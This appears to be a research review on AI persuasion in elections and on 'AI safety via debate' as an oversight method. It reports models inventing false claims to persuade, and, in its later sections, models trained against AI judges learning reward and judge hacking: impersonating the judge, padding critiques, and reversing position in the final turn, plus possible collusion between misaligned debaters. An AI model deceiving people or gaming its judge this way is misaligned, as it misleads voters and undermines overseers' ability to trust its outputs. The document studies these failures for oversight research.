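Listeners mostly couldn't tell which claims were accurate. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

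Two studies from December 2025, both described in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, had already linked persuasion to the number of claims a chatbot makes. In the *Nature* study, more than 2,000 Americans chatted with a bot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and they moved a couple of points toward its candidate. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, reports that opposition voters shifted by 10 points or more in many cases.

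The other study, in *Science*, had nearly 77,000 British participants. Bots that made more factual claims persuaded more people. However, David Rand, a senior author of both papers, says bots start making claims up when they run out of true ones. The most persuasive models also made the most false statements, according to an MIT Technology Review report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters Better Than Political Ads*.

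When two AI persuaders compete, the side with fewer true facts might invent some to keep up. Two bots as talkative as those in the British experiments would give a voter about 74 checkable claims in half an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues think AI persuasion could leave citizens better informed, but only if its claims are more accurate than the advocacy they replace and people can absorb them.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

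If being true made a claim more persuasive, opposed AI systems would not cancel out, because the one arguing for the truth would tend to win. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. An AI system then argued for or against the theory. An automated fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories false and 2 percent true.

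The table shows how many points belief moved and how many of the claims supporting the theories were false. The instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence in every row except the third.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
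| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

Arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage when the models were free to lie, but it produced more of the very large changes. In the first experiment, 16 percent of those who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it.

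Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the effect of promoting a conspiracy theory by about two thirds and barely affected debunking. When told to promote a theory under this instruction, the model didn't argue for it in about 15 percent of conversations, and in those it often argued against it. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was less persuasive than without the instruction. A fourth recent model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories even without that instruction. It usually argued against them instead, and belief in them fell by 14 points.

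In these results, the two halves of Broockman's conjecture hold under different conditions. The two sides' effects on opinion cancel out most completely when their advocates are equally skilled and equally willing to mislead. People learn more when the side that is wrong can't find a willing advocate, in which case the effects don't cancel out at all.

A rival might counter misleading arguments that accuracy rules allow. Standard GPT-4o still raised belief by 11.5 points in the quarter of its conversations where its claims were most accurate. It could mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A fact-checker who checks each claim may find nothing false, but an opponent can supply the missing context.

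### What a second AI can repair

After the AI had promoted a theory, a second AI corrected it. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief in the theory by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. So listeners who then hear the other side can end up better informed than before the AI misled them. GPT-4o made all the corrections, and they worked even when the newer, more persuasive models had promoted the theory.

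But these participants still believed their theory more strongly than those who had heard only the case against it, who ended 12.1 points below their starting point. The gap was wider in the second experiment, where the two groups ended 3.2 and 12.9 points below their starting points, respectively. This comparison is only rough, because the conversations differed in more than their order. Still, it suggests that hearing a dishonest advocate as well as an honest one can leave listeners worse informed than hearing only the honest one.

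The correcting AI also had advantages that a rival campaign's bot would normally lack. Participants first read a notice that the earlier AI might have used false information, and had to confirm that they understood this. The correcting AI saw the whole earlier conversation, including the earlier AI's secret instructions, and could rebut each false claim. It also had the last word, whereas a campaign bot's opponent can reply. Costello and colleagues did not test what happens when someone hears the truth first and then a determined promoter of the theory.

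They do suggest that truth might win if opposed bots competed, because corrections might spread further than falsehoods. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. After hearing the case against their theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Hearing the case for a theory had much weaker effects on what people would post, even with the models that changed beliefs the most. People seem to be more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they believe. But nobody published these posts, so the results show only what people said they would do.

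In all these studies, participants heard a single persuader argue a question, apart from the correction at the end. Very few studies test the conjecture directly. *Argumentative Experience* (Li Shi and colleagues, 2024), an eye-tracking study, comes closer. It compared an ordinary search system with one in which several AI personas debated a controversial issue. The debates did more to reduce people's bias toward material they agreed with and their conviction in their initial beliefs.

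But one system played all the personas, and none of them had anything to gain from winning. And becoming less sure is an improvement only for people who were too sure to begin with. A better test would use questions with known answers, have people hear neither side, one side, or both sides in either order, and then score the accuracy of their beliefs.

### Unequal reach

Opposed persuaders can cancel out only if they reach the same people about equally. Spending on AI-made ads in the 2026 American midterms was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to a Poynter count cited in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). That spending was far from evenly split, with Republican-affiliated groups behind 90 percent of the ads.

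*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), an earlier count by the Wesleyan Media Project, attributes 83 percent of the spending to Republican candidates and groups and 14 percent to the Democratic side. The project calls its count an underestimate, because no federal rule requires campaigns to disclose their use of AI, and 69 percent of the ads it found didn't disclose it. The imbalance may partly reflect which ads researchers could recognize as using AI.

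These figures show that two parties with access to the same technology may adopt it at very different rates. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Democratic operatives as warier of AI, partly because of privacy. But the figures cover how campaigns made their ads, which is weak evidence about what voters heard. A Democrat could answer an AI-made ad with an ordinary one. Ads also can't hold a conversation, which is what made the AI systems in the experiments so persuasive.

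Both sides have used AI in text messages. CBS News reports that Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House in West Virginia, used chatbots to text voters despite being "pretty against AI." In a Wisconsin Supreme Court race, a group supporting the candidate Chris Taylor had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million undecided voters. Just over 10,000 of them, or about 1%, replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. One supplier quoted in OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026) had a similar rate, with 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from two and a half million texts.

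At that rate, few people would hear both sides. Suppose 1 percent of voters talk to each side's bot, and those who talk to one are no more or less likely to talk to the other. About 2 percent of voters would talk to at least one bot, but only one in 10,000 would talk to both. About 199 in 200 of those who talk to a bot would hear only one side. People who answer one campaign's text are probably more likely to answer another's. But even if they were ten times as likely as the average voter, only about one in 19 of those reached would hear both sides.

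Most of these people also won't make the opposing case themselves. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed questions such as the best time of day to exercise. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person and others to a chatbot. Those who thought it was a chatbot argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and they were persuaded more.

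### Unequal skill, timing and honesty

Opposing AI persuaders may not have equal effects even if they use the same technology, and which side benefits can depend on the format. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot that covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbot worked in the policy more often when arguing for it. Opponents had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned the policy, compared with 1.8 for supporters. In a separate test with openly persuasive conversations, the imbalance went the other way. Supporters moved 0.42 standard deviations against the policy, while opponents moved only 0.22 toward it.

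Money may widen such differences. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analyzed 146 experiments in which American campaigns tested their ads. Testing helped because it is hard to predict which ads will persuade, but the gains went mainly to campaigns rich enough to run the persuasive ads widely. If testing also improves AI persuasion, the richer side will probably gain more from it.

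Timing matters too, because the effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed some of their listeners five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A campaign that talks to a voter months before an election will hardly offset a rival that talks to the same voter just before it.

The two sides' bots may also differ in accuracy. In the *Nature* study, bots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, in every country and with every model. Even if both sides were equally persuasive, listeners could end up with balanced opinions but more false beliefs about the subjects one side discussed than about those the other did.

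If both sides do get the same technology, the companies that supply it gain influence. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a supplier could favor one side by deciding which positions its models will argue for. GPT-5.2's refusal to promote conspiracy theories was such a decision, and it helped the truth. In an ordinary policy dispute, the same power could leave one side without a good advocate, even if that side was right.

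### Small effects outside the laboratory

Opposed persuaders might also cancel out because neither has much effect. Velez and colleagues recruited 3,160 registered voters, who used a chatbot for four weeks before the researchers secretly changed its instructions for some of them so that it argued for one side of a policy issue. After eight more weeks, those users had moved 0.034 standard deviations toward that side. A single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the secret change shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

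Forty percent of users never saw the policy mentioned, even though the researchers had chosen a topic that touches on jobs and money and had added economic news and suggested questions to create more openings. Users who did see the hidden arguments shifted their views by only about 0.07 standard deviations. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and felt less inclined to recommend it.

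People rarely bring up politics with chatbots on their own. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis from late September 2026, weeks before the midterms, in which elections or voting came up in about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence that AI persuasion works outside studies, even though every campaign could use it. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks AI's advantage in the lab probably doesn't carry over to the real world.

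If they are right, opinion will stay roughly where it is, as the conjecture predicts, but people won't have heard better arguments. There is still little evidence, because an effect of about a point is hard to detect in an election result. Velez and colleagues note that effects as small as those they found could matter in a close race, and chatbots may have more chances to persuade people as people rely on them more in daily life.

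## Does a debate between AI systems lead a judge to the right answer?

Few voters will listen to both campaigns' bots, but someone who supervises an AI system can have two systems argue before a judge who hears both. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train AI systems on questions that their supervisors can't answer themselves.

Supervisors can train an AI system on easy tasks by showing it what to do. On harder ones, such as making a robot do a backflip, they can still approve good attempts and reject bad ones. Both methods fail once a wrong answer looks as good to the supervisor as a right one. A second AI system might point out the flaw, but the supervisor may not be able to tell whether the flaw is real, so the first system needs a chance to reply. Irving and colleagues let this exchange continue until it reaches a point small enough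 for a person to judge. OpenAI's announcement of the idea, *AI safety via debate* (2018), expressed hope that a method like it could train AI systems on tasks far beyond human ability while keeping them in line with human preferences.

### Two debaters and a judge

Both systems see the same question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then the judge picks a winner. Training rewards each system only for winning, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one.

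Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. One debater proposes Alaska, and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement may change the judge's opinion, and the debate ends when one side has no reply that would change it again. The judge hears only this line of argument, not every fact about both places, on the theory that each debater chooses its strongest reply at every step.

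The proposal rests on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." This is easy to show for some questions. Suppose a debater claims that there are 80,000 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. It must then give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. These must add up to 80,000, so at least one of them is also false, and the opponent points to it. Repeating this about 20 times narrows the dispute to a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime. The opponent has to know which half's count is false, so arguments whose flaw nobody can find are a problem for debate.

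The rules meet several of the conditions under which, in theory, rival advocates reveal the truth. The debaters' interests are strictly opposed, so they can't both gain by keeping quiet. Each debater's payoff also jumps once the judge thinks its answer is the more likely one, as the prosecutor's did at 50 percent. If both could supply any piece of evidence and the judge reasoned perfectly, the judge should learn the right answer. Experiments can test how far real debaters and judges fall short of this. Most make one debater defend a wrong answer to see whether the honest one wins. If honest arguments beat every dishonest one, debaters who can choose what to argue should argue honestly.

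### When only the debaters can see the evidence

Irving and colleagues ran a first test of debate with images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a program that had learned to recognize digits from a few random pixels, saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing six pixels in all. They could not fake a pixel, but they could pick misleading ones. The judge named the right digit 59 percent of the time when it was shown six random pixels. In the debates, the honest side beat every possible lie on 89 percent of the images. That figure fell to 74 percent when the liar didn't have to name its digit in advance and could adapt its lie.

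Experiments in ordinary language from 2022 to 2024 mostly used a reading test in which the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) tried debates of one or two turns between people, which did not make judges significantly more accurate. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) found that longer debates helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were GPT-4. In an experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), debates between language models brought non-expert human judges to 88 percent accuracy. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to nine tasks, with language models as judges. Debate clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only where the text was hidden from the judge. On mathematics, logic and science questions that the judge could see in full,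 it helped a little or not at all. Even on the hidden texts, judges did better when they could read the text themselves.

Hidden-text debates come close to verifiable disclosure. Both debaters have the same text, a program confirms that their quotations are genuine, and one debater always wants the judge to know the right answer. Milgrom and Roberts's condition for full revelation therefore holds, but judges still miss some answers because they see only a few quotations and don't always interpret them correctly. When the judge can already see all the evidence, a debater can add only reasoning, which the judge must be able to follow.

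### What the second debater prevents

Two recent experiments tested debate on people who already had opinions about the subject. Both compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for a randomly assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. According to *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many of the judges' mistakes in Michael's consultancies came from consultants obscuring the relevant evidence.

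Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. The judges rated whether claims were true or false, such as the claim that homemade masks block less than surgical masks. They then spent three rounds questioning either two copies of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides (debate) or a single copy (consultancy). In 448 sessions of each kind, accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with consultancy. Most of the difference came from the mainstream judges, whose final accuracy was 71 percent after debates and 56 percent after consultancies. For skeptics, the figures were 69 and 64 percent, a gap that could be due to chance.

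Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people. The questions were about unfamiliar developments in science and technology, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only researched them and gave up. In the main debate experiment, 92 people chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

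The two groups are hard to compare because the debate group started ten points lower, at 41 percent. With two possible answers, it would have reached 50 percent just by ignoring its beliefs and guessing at random, which is over half of its improvement. The consultancy group had no such easy gain available. The debate group's final score, 53 right answers out of 92, is also less impressive than its rise, since random guessing would do at least that well about one time in eleven.

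A fairer comparison separates people who started out right from those who started out wrong. The shares in this table follow from both studies' reported results.

| | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 15% | 45% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 31% | 46% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 11% | 35% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 44% | 41% |

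Debate corrected wrong answers no more often than consultancy did. It did better because far fewer people gave up a right answer. If half of each group in Carro's experiment had started out right and these rates had stayed the same, 62 percent of the debate group and 49 percent of the consultancy group would have finished right. The rates are based on small numbers (only four people in the debate group gave up a right answer), but the much larger COVID-19 study shows the same pattern.

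The second debater mainly limits the damage that a wrong adviser can do, but it also makes judges less accurate when the adviser is right. In the COVID-19 study, judges' final accuracy was about 84 percent after talking to a consultant who argued for the truth, about 37 percent after talking to one who argued against it, and 70 percent after a debate. If judges responded to advisers the same way regardless of the advisers' reliability, a lone adviser would have to be right about 70 percent of the time to do as well as a debate. Many AI systems are more accurate than that. When Kenton and colleagues' consultants could choose their own answer, they chose the right one on 71 to 88 percent of questions, depending on the type of task.

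That makes debate a poor choice for someone who wants everyday advice from a mostly reliable chatbot. A supervisor, however, wants to catch the cases in which the AI system is wrong. Kenton and colleagues found that judges believed a consultant about equally often whether it had chosen the right or the wrong answer. When an opponent argued against the choice, judges rejected wrong answers much more often, but they also accepted right ones slightly less often.

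Consultancy also made people surer of themselves without making them more accurate. In Carro's experiment, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale after consultancies, and from 58 to 68 after debates. The COVID-19 judges' ratings, read as probabilities, had an average squared error of 0.34 after consultancies and 0.23 after debates. Answering "50 percent" every time would have had an error of 0.25, so even after debates their ratings were only slightly better than having no opinion.

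Confident verdicts were more often right. Across the people in Carro's experiments who read a debate and then either decided alone or discussed it with others, 61 percent of verdicts were right. Among verdicts given with a confidence of 75 or more, 74 percent were. A supervisor could use only the confident verdicts, but would need far more debates for each usable verdict.

### A critic who knows more than the judge

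Using people as judges is slow and expensive, so developers would like weaker AI systems to do it. In Carro's experiments, AI judges improved much less consistently than people did. Without any special instructions, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop just short of statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 percent. Many of the facts were probably in these models' training data, so they had less to learn from a debate than the human judges did.

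Carro and colleagues also told AI judges to hold a true or a false belief about each topic. Debate slightly reinforced the belief assigned to Claude Sonnet 4. Its accuracy rose from 91 to 93 percent with the true belief and fell from 13 to 8 percent with the false one. But the researchers told it both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to change its mind if it heard good reasons, so it may have been role-playing. Rahman and colleagues had more success with GPT-4o judges that imitated their human participants. These judges were 78.5 percent accurate after debates, compared with 70.1 percent for the participants.

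Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such mixed results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They used 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles, with no information hidden from the judge. A *proposer* wrote a solution and argued for it, and the judge decided whether it was correct. In the debates, a *critic* also said whether it agreed with the proposer before the judge decided. The table shows how much adding the critic improved the judge's score out of 100, which gives equal weight to recognizing right solutions and recognizing wrong ones. It also shows how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

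| Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from the critic | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The third gain shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. The critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones in the first three pairings, but not in the last two. The judges in those two pairings also checked less once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarize the disagreement instead of settling it. Because both problems occurred in the same two pairings, the experiment can't show which mattered more. Five pairings are also too few to establish a rule.

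Theory would predict both conditions. A second advocate can inform the listener only by supplying something the listener lacks, and an objection gives the listener little reason to believe it unless it is checked. Kenton and colleagues' results also fit. Debate made judges less accurate on questions they could see in full when the same model served as judge and debater, and it didn't help the weakest judge. But a judge who knows little can still benefit from debate. Carro's human participants presumably knew far less about the topics than Claude Opus 4.5 did, and debate helped them.

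Very little of the gain in Elasky's experiment came from back-and-forth argument. In the pairings where debate helped, removing the rebuttals left 94 to 99 percent of the verdicts unchanged, and the judge's score was within three points of the critic's own. The critic could agree with the proposer, so it worked more like a second opinion than an opposing lawyer. It also couldn't push the proposer to write a better solution, because the solution was already written. In Wu and Ye's guessing game, too, most of the extra information came from the rival's own evidence.

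The critic helped mostly by reducing the share of wrong solutions that judges approved, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points in the three successful pairings. Supervisors care especially about this mistake because rewarding a wrong answer teaches an AI system to produce more like it. A second proposer-style consultant, which used as much computation as a critic, did not close the gap on the programming problems.

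### Several judges instead of one

Irving and colleagues worried that people might keep their existing beliefs whatever the debaters said. One remedy they suggested was a majority vote among several judges. Carro and colleagues tested this by sorting people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counting each group's votes. The majority was right in 43 percent of groups before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. Giving more weight to confident votes raised the post-debate figure to 65 percent.

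This is about what arithmetic predicts. Individuals in the experiments that supplied these groups were right about 59 percent of the time after reading a debate. If three such judges make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 63 percent of the time. By the same arithmetic, a majority does worse than its members when each is right less than half the time. Before the debate, individuals were right 48 percent of the time and majorities only 43 percent.

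How much a bigger panel can help depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. If each judge independently has a 60 percent chance of being right on every question, a majority of 101 judges will be right about 98 percent of the time. If instead all the judges are right on the same 60 percent of questions and wrong on the rest, adding judges changes nothing. A debater who knew which questions fooled the judges could then win by lying on every one of them. Winning a judge's approval by exploiting their systematic errors instead of by being right is called *judge hacking*. Most of these experiments report average accuracy, which can't distinguish the two cases because it is 60 percent in both.

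After discussing a debate in small groups, people were more confident but no more accurate. The share of their answers that were right went from 63 to 62 percent, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict, their accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent. Going from three AI judges to seven produced no reliable gain under any method.

When seven judges based on different models discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58 to 64 percent, while the accuracy of seven copies of one model fell slightly. The difference seems to come from which judges in the minority changed their answers. In panels of copies, they gave up a right answer 16.5 percent of the time and a wrong one only 8.6 percent of the time. In mixed panels, they gave up a right answer 11 percent of the time and a wrong one 28 percent of the time. But Carro and colleagues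 also gave the mixed judges different personal backgrounds, so the improvement may not come from using different models.

### Tricks of rhetoric

The debaters in these experiments argued fairly conventionally. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one debater uses rhetorical tricks. In debates about four short detective stories with known solutions, one AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had suspected most. The debaters could interpret the story's facts but not invent any. For each story, the researchers produced one ordinary debate and 16 altered ones, in which one side made its argument longer, added jargon, used faulty logic, or relied on the judge's attachment to the first information they heard.

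369 people each read one debate and named the culprit, with a bonus for being right. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, and the true effect probably lies between 3 and 14 points. The separate estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant alone. The experiment is good evidence that style can sway verdicts without new evidence, but it doesn't show which of the tricks matter most.

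The estimate covers only a selected set of tricks. Liu and colleagues first tried the altered debates on six AI judges and kept a debate only if it moved at least one judge toward the side with the trick and none away from it. The experiment therefore tests whether material that sways AI judges also sways people. Training would select tricks in a similar way, since a debater would keep whatever had worked on its judge, but Liu and colleagues instructed their debaters to use the tricks and did not train them.

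The judges' overall accuracy, which was close to chance, is at least as troubling as the tricks. They were right 63 percent of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to speaking order, but the honest side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the second pair may have been harder. Judges who cited physical evidence for their choice were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who gave other reasons. Better judges or easier stories might explain that difference, but instructions that direct judges to physical evidence are worth testing.

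A shift of 8.6 points is slightly larger than the seven points that Rahman's judges gained from debates. If it carried over to that setting, a liar who used tricks against a plain-spoken opponent could cancel the benefit. However, the opponent in Liu's experiment was unusually passive, because it gave the same speeches as in the ordinary debate and never pointed out the padding or the faulty logic. Only 88 participants correctly identified which side was using a trick, and they chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. They may have been more careful readers to begin with, so a better test would be a debate in which the opponent points out the trick. The opponent would have a strong reason to do so, since any vote the liar loses goes to the other side, whereas a hotel that exposes its rivals' hidden fees may not win any guests.

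## What do AI debaters learn when they are trained to win?

Liu and colleagues told their debaters which rhetorical tricks to use, but a debater in training has to discover what wins from the judge's scores. In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries many answers, a judge scores them, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. If the judge tends to favor the longer argument, the model learns to write longer arguments, whether or not they are right. Experiments with untrained debaters therefore show how well a judge does before debaters have had a chance to learn its weaknesses.

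### How a model learns to fool its judge

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward by exploiting faults in the scoring instead of doing the task. Judge hacking is reward hacking that exploits faults in the judge. Researchers can detect it by using questions whose answers they know but hide from both the model and the judge. If the judge's scores rise while the model's accuracy does not, the model is learning to persuade.

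Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models to solve grade-school math problems. The only reward came from another language model, which read each solution and judged whether the final answer was right. The judge stayed fixed during training, and there was no critic. The table shows the smaller model's results over 150 training steps, on problems it had not trained on.

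| Judge | Solutions the judge accepted | Solutions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Judges can accept very simple errors. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The larger trained model got all three numbers right but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the best judge in the table accepted the answer.

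When Wang rewarded the smaller model for answers that were actually correct, its accuracy didn't clearly improve either, so the judge didn't cause the lack of progress. But accuracy did collapse with the weakest judges, which didn't happen in this control.

### A critic with the opposite payoff

Debate adds an opponent who gains when the judge rejects a bad answer. A 2023 attempt to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that training did improve accuracy. Because both projects assigned each debater an answer, which was wrong half the time, they could not test whether a model would learn to give better answers of its own.

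*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment that trained AI debaters on competition mathematics problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. A *generator* writes a solution, and a *critic* critiques it. One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, plays both roles with different instructions, and neither the opponent nor the judge sees its private reasoning. The judge is a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which does not change during training. It reads the exchange eight separate times and votes each time on whether the generator's final answer is correct.

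The generator's reward is its share of the votes, and the critic's reward is the remaining share. If the generator wins six of eight votes, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. In most runs, the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But conceding loses votes, and by late in training the critic rarely conceded. Critics with openly adversarial instructions ended up behaving the same way.

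Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, compare the critic to a defense attorney who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the facts, and they accept that the critic may lie. After training, they keep only the generator's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so the critic serves only to train the generator.

The researchers measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth using a correlation, which is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 54 of those and 8 of the wrong ones, or 62 in all. The correlation is 0.71. If the generator learns a style that gets 58 right and 32 wrong solutions accepted, its reward rises from 62 to 90 percent although it solves no more problems than before, and the correlation falls to 0.27.

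Without a critic, the correlation fell steadily. Accuracy rose and then declined, while the reward kept climbing. With a critic, the correlation held up for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. The table shows the highest accuracy on problems the model had not trained on.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
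| The true answers | 77.3% |

Training on the true answers, which shows roughly what is possible, beats the judge alone by 4.7 points. Debate beats the judge alone by 2.1 points, or 45 percent of that gap. The paper gives a 99.9 percent probability that debate's peak is really higher, but notes that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

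The lasting accuracy matters more than the two-point gain. A developer who has the true answers can stop training when accuracy peaks, but would then have no need for a judge. A developer without them sees only the reward, which keeps rising after accuracy starts to fall. Choosing the version of the model with the highest reward could therefore mean choosing one of the least accurate. With a method whose accuracy levels off and stays there, the developer doesn't need to know when to stop.

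Some of the delay before hacking may come from slower learning, though. The debate runs used a learning rate a quarter as large, and only about half of each batch trained the generator. Slower learning alone would not explain the higher peak or the difference in what the models learned to write. Without a critic, the generator began inserting comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. These comments appeared in about 90 percent of solutions by 30 percent of the way through training, and in almost all by 60 percent. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Generators that faced a critic didn't learn to impersonate, although they still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

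Kenton and colleagues also tried telling the generator to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction with or without a critic, apparently because solving the problem was the easier way to win. They call this a mild test, since a model that had acquired a dishonest goal in earlier training might be harder to correct. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that two already misaligned systems could collude to fool the judge, so they would start debate training before systems become misaligned.

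### When the critic hacks the judge

The critic can exploit the judge too. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, which didn't limit the length of critiques, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favored length. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the generator's accuracy then collapsed.

The generator gains from being right by the difference between the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong solutions. If the judge accepts 90 percent of right solutions and 30 percent of wrong ones, the gain is 60 points. If the critic persuades the judge to accept only 40 percent of right solutions and 10 percent of wrong ones, the gain is still 30 points, so the generator keeps learning even though the judge now rejects most right solutions. But if the critic wins 98 percent of the time whether the solution is right or wrong, the generator gains nothing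 by being right.

The researchers restored the balance by penalizing critiques that exceeded a word limit. They tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, and accuracy held up with all three. At 150 words the critic grew more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated. However, a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will by default produce critics that hack the judge unless there is some such restriction.

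A smaller project by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), described in *Research update*, found much the same behavior. They trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters as both proposer and critic on easier mathematics problems, with a weaker Llama model with 8 billion parameters as the judge. The proposer became more accurate, finishing between a model trained without a critic and one trained on the true answers. But the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn every one in harsh, emotional language. In debates with four turns, the critic first agreed with the solution, then called it incorrect in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Replacing the judge with a copy of the debaters' own model slowed this change but did not prevent it. Each setup was run only once.

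In terms of the arithmetic above, the judge accepted fewer right solutions but evidently still preferred them to wrong ones strongly enough for the proposer to learn.

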